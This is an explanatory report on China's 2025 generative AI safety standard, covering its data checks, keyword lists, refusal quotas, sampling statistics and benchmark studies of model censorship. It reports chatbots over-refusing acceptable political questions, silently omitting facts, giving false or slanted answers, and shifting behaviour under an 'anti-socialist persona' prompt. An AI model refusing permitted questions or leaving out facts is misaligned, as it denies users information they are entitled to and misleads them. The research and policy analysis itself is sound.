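The catalogue entry *Cybersecurity technology* (2025) lists the standard as "recommended", so it is not binding in itself. The binding rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which seven government bodies issued in July 2023. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, explain that Article 17 requires services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people to complete a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before release. Companies that break the rules face penalties under China's cybersecurity and data laws.

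According to its introduction, the standard supports this filing process. The national committee on cybersecurity standards, TC260, was more explicit in the standard's predecessor, a technical document titled *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). It told companies to assess their services by the document's methods and submit the report when they filed. A company that ignored the new standard would presumably need another way to convince the regulator that its service was safe. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the filing, and local offices had registered another 955 applications that use filed models, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

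The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translated the standard into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). In its introduction, CSET says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

### From training data to test questions

| Part of the assessment | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Result needed |
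|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | None | 4,000 items of each type | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | None | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| Keyword library | 10,000 keywords | None | Updates at least weekly |
| Questions for testing generated content | 2,000 | 1,000 for people and 1,000 for software | At least 90% acceptable in both |
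| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | Model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | 300 | Model refuses at most 5% |

Content is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. The checks begin before training. A company tests a random sample from each source, such as a website or dataset, before and after collecting the data. It can't use the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", a category that covers 29 of the 31 risks. It then filters the remaining data using keywords, classifiers, human spot checks or other methods.

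The samples in the table test the result of this filtering. Text, images, audio and video each need their own sample of 4,000 items, whereas the 2024 document required 4,000 from the training data as a whole. The standard does not explain why the pass mark is higher for software checks than for human checks. One possible reason is that software misses more faults. If it caught half of the faulty items and wrongly flagged none, data that scored 98% would be only 96% acceptable. The software may also resemble the filters that cleaned the data, and so tend to overlook the same faults.

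Human review is strictest for the labelled examples used to teach a model what is unsafe. Each example must be approved by someone other than the person who labelled it.

The keyword library must have at least 200 keywords for each of eight mainly political and criminal risks and 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination. These minimums add up to 2,500 of the required 10,000 keywords, so companies decide how to distribute the other 7,500. The required total is about 25 times the number of English entries on Shutterstock's list, and a longer list matches more harmless text as well as more harmful text. The standard doesn't specify how the matching should work.

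Classifiers must cover all 31 risks, but the standard sets no limit on their misses or false rejections. A classifier that never flagged anything would give every model a perfect score on the software check. The separate human check protects against this.

The 90% pass rate for generated content applies to text as it leaves the model, before other software changes or blocks it, so it limits how much faulty text the model produces rather than how much reaches users. Pan and Xu note that the Interim Measures also require companies to screen out illegal content. The standard requires companies to check what users type with keywords, classifiers or similar tools, but explicitly requires a review of generated text only for models that run on a user's own device, such as a phone. Asia Business Daily's *What Are President Xi Jinping's Achievements?* reported in 2024 that companies were building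 additional software to replace answers in real time.

Most of the numbers are the same as in 2024, but their status has changed. The main text of the 2025 standard contains the 90% pass rate and a general rule on refusals. The list sizes, sample sizes and refusal percentages are now in an appendix "for reference", although the main text refers to that appendix for its test method. The 2024 document had all of these in its main text, with sample sizes and pass rates as requirements and list sizes as recommendations. It also had separate 1,000-question tests for keywords and classifiers, which the new standard combines.

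Other changes give companies more freedom. Under the 2024 document, companies were to take measures such as suspending a user who entered illegal or unhealthy text three times in a row or five times in a day. They now set and announce their own limits. The new standard also drops a ban on training with information that China blocks, a rule that services built on another company's model must use a filed model, and a warning about AI that might deceive people or copy itself. Other regulations may still cover some of these points.

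### The 31 risks

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum keywords per risk | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography | 200 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, beliefs, gender, age, health | 100 | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets | None | 20 |
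| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to health | None | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless medical answers | None | 20 |

The 90% pass rate combines all of these risks, so a racist joke, a breach of privacy and a call to overthrow the socialist system each count as one failure. Many publishers would want to prevent most of the listed faults, but the first group also includes harm to the national image, with no exception for true criticism.

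The standard gives accuracy a smaller role. It lists inaccuracy as a separate risk only for services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information, psychological counselling and finance. Even for these services, an answer can count as inaccurate because it grossly contradicts "mainstream perception", which is not always correct. Other services must take measures to reduce errors but have no minimum accuracy to meet. "False and harmful information" is on the list for every service, so a dangerous falsehood can still count as a failure, but a harmless error, such as the wrong founding year for the festival in the earlier example, probably would not.

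### A limit on refusals

A model that refused every question would pass a test that only checked its output for unacceptable content, so the standard also uses two sets of questions to test refusals. The first contains questions the model must refuse, with at least 20 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups. The second contains questions it must not refuse, with at least 20 on each of 13 subjects. These include China's political system, history, ethnic groups, and heroes and martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health.

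A cautious filter is most likely to reject acceptable questions on these subjects. A pupil's question about how the National People's Congress elects the president, for example, may share most of its keywords with a call to abolish the congress. Asia Business Daily reported that the regulator capped refusals so that chatbots would not evade all political topics.

The two limits allow a miss rate of at most 5% on the first set and a false rejection rate of at most 5% on the second. Several of the guard models described earlier have no published false rejection rate. A publisher could use the same approach by keeping one set of drafts that its pipeline must reject and another of sensitive but acceptable drafts that it must pass.

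A model could meet both limits and still be wrong in most of its refusals if few questions should be refused, as with the rejections in the first section. If 100 of 10,000 questions should be refused, a model exactly at both limits would correctly refuse 95 of them and wrongly refuse 495 others.

The main text requires a model to refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or obviously try to obtain illegal or unhealthy content, and to answer all others. This rule can be hard to apply. A press report quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* found that most Chinese chatbots rejected questions about what happened on 4 June 1989, the date of the Tiananmen Square massacre. A neutral question about that date is not obviously extreme, so a model should answer it under the rule, but a frank answer could count as harming the national image. A vague answer may satisfy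 both requirements. A company can also put such a question in the set its model must refuse, or leave it out of both that set and the set its model should answer.

The standard makes an exception for specialised models. A medical chatbot, for example, can leave Chinese history out of the questions it must answer, but the questions it must refuse then have to cover history.

### What the samples can detect

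For a random sample of n questions and a pass rate p, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n).

With 1,000 questions and a pass rate of 90%, the margin of error is 1.9 percentage points, so the true rate could be from 88.1% to 91.9%. A model whose true rate was 88% would have about a 3% chance of passing the human check, and one at 89% about a 17% chance. The test can distinguish a poor model from a good one but is unreliable near 90%. The standard sets no limit on repeat tests. A model at 89% that took the test five times, with new questions each time, would have about a 60% chance of passing at least once.

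More seriously, a high average can hide complete failure on particular risks. If a set of 2,000 questions has the minimum of 20 on a risk, a sample of 1,000 would include about 10 of them. A model could fail every question on nine such risks, including defamation, privacy and trade secrets, and still average 91%. For a risk with 50 questions, the sample would include about 25. Even if the model answered all 25 acceptably, it could still fail on up to 12% of similar questions, by the rule of three.

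The refusal tests are smaller. With 300 questions, the margin of error around a 5% refusal rate is 2.5 percentage points, and a model that wrongly refused 7% of acceptable questions would pass about one time in ten. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 1,800 questions. A model could also refuse every question about Chinese history and still pass. If 20 of the 500 questions were about history, about 12 would appear in the sample of 300, fewer than the 15 refusals allowed.

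Sampling error hardly matters in the software check of training data, because a 10% sample of a large collection may contain billions of words. The main uncertainty is how many faults the software misses.

Companies can exceed the minimums, and official tests can be much larger. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) describes a government institute's safety benchmark with 400,000 Chinese prompts. A larger sample reduces the margin of error, but detecting a failure on a single risk would require a separate pass rate for each risk.

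### Safety, growth and censorship

According to its introduction, the standard is meant to establish a safety baseline for a technology that is useful but has created new risks. The Cyberspace Administration of China says the filing system promotes both innovation and orderly use. These aims can conflict. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that China's leaders favour growth when they feel technologically vulnerable and tighten ideological control when they feel strong. The limit on refusals serves both aims, since a chatbot that avoids politics altogether is less useful to customers and can't present the official view.

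Critics argue that much of what the standard calls safety is censorship. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* concluded that the May 2024 draft dealt with some cybersecurity concerns but mainly targeted content the Communist Party finds objectionable. CSET's examples ranged from pornography, hate speech and defamation to criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. *Controlling information in the age of AI* tested three Chinese chatbots and found that all three kept strictly to official narratives.

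The text of the standard supports the critics on this point. Article 4 of the Interim Measures requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and the standard turns that requirement into keywords, test questions and a pass rate. The same methods also screen for racism and breaches of privacy, so whether a keyword library or classifier amounts to censorship depends on what the company is required to screen for.

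### Testing models against the rules

*Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 2,303 questions in Chinese. Of these, 2,100 came from a test suite by Fudan University and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, both of which helped draft the standard. Legal scholars helped write the other 203, which concern China's constitution. Three language models judged by majority vote whether each answer complied with the 2024 document and whether it was a refusal.

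The table gives the compliance rates of ten of the models.

| Chinese model | Compliance | Other model | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 98.0% | Claude 4.5 | 98.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 96.8% | GPT-5.1 | 95.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 91.6% | Gemma 2 27B | 89.0% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 86.4% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.2% |
| Yi 34B | 73.2% | Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0% |

Five of the 11 models from outside China met the compliance threshold, although their developers had probably not designed them for Chinese rules. On average, Chinese models did better in every category. The gap was widest on the constitution and socialist core values and narrowest on commercial violations, where the rules are more similar across countries.

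A refusal can count as a compliant answer, so a high compliance score does not show that a model is useful. In a separate experiment, the researchers prompted each model to adopt an anti-socialist persona. Chinese models then refused 98% of the questions, up from 80%, and their compliance rose from 97.0% to 98.8%. Compliance among the other models fell from 88.6% to 75.4%. When the researchers also told the models not to refuse, compliance fell to 90.6% for Chinese models and 61.4% for the others.

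The judges agreed with a majority of three legal experts on 98.8% of 249 answers. The published figures imply that only 22 of those answers broke the rules and that the judges caught 21 of them. With so few violations, the judges' true recall could be as low as about 77%. A single judge without expert feedback caught only 13 of the 22 but was still 94.4% accurate, because most answers were compliant. Most of the questions have also been public since 2024, so developers may have trained newer models on them.

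### What models decline to discuss

The benchmark measures how well a model follows the rules, and a model can do well on it by leaving out facts. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, looked for such omissions in 156,486 answers from 14 models. The prompts asked about 2,371 political figures in up to six languages. The researchers call a refusal "hard censorship" and the omission of an important point "soft censorship", without assuming that either is deliberate. They counted a point as important if at least 80% of the models mentioned it.

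Only 3.3% of all responses were refusals, but DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more often when asked about Chinese figures than about others. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan seldom refused questions about Chinese figures but often omitted information. A limit on refusals would not detect these omissions, because the model still answers.

The evidence on omissions is weaker than the evidence on refusals. In the English answers, enough models agreed on an important point about accusations of crimes for only 9 of the 57 figures born in China, so one omission changes a model's rate by 11 percentage points. Most of the models that determined what was important were Western, and Wenxiaoyan's answers were shorter than average. Models from outside China also refused questions. Two Russian models often refused questions in Russian, and Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often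 when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries.

The form of a refusal can indicate which stage caused it. DeepSeek and Gemini sometimes returned an error instead of text, which suggests that a separate filter had blocked the question or answer. Qwen's refusals varied in wording, which suggests that the model had learned to refuse during training. A company could fix a filter's false rejections by changing the filter, but might have to retrain the model to fix those it learned in training.

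Pan and Xu found much higher refusal rates when they asked models 145 questions about Chinese politics 100 times each. Many of the questions were about events or people that the government is known to censor. In Chinese, the refusal rates were 60% for BaiChuan, 36% for DeepSeek, 32% for Baidu's Ernie Bot and 10% for ChatGLM, compared with at most 2.8% for the five models from outside China. The Chinese models might still have met the 5% limit, since companies could place many of these questions in the set that a model must refuse.

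Some answers were also false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the models from outside China. The answer about Liu would pass a test that counts only refusals.

Pan and Xu tested two other explanations for the gap in refusals between Chinese models and the rest. If Chinese training data were the main cause, each model should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. The models did refuse more in Chinese, but the difference was much smaller than the gap between the two groups. If the cause were weaker technology or different customers, the gap should also appear on harmless topics, but it was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. The researchers think regulation is probably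 an important cause but say their study can't prove it. The models date from 2023 and January 2025, before the new standard took effect, so the results can't show what it has changed.

Censorship can affect a model without any filter or refusal. Waight (2026) found that state-coordinated media in training data can influence models that China does not regulate. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. A publisher that uses a Western model to write about China in Chinese could therefore receive slanted drafts that its profanity and hate speech filters would not catch.
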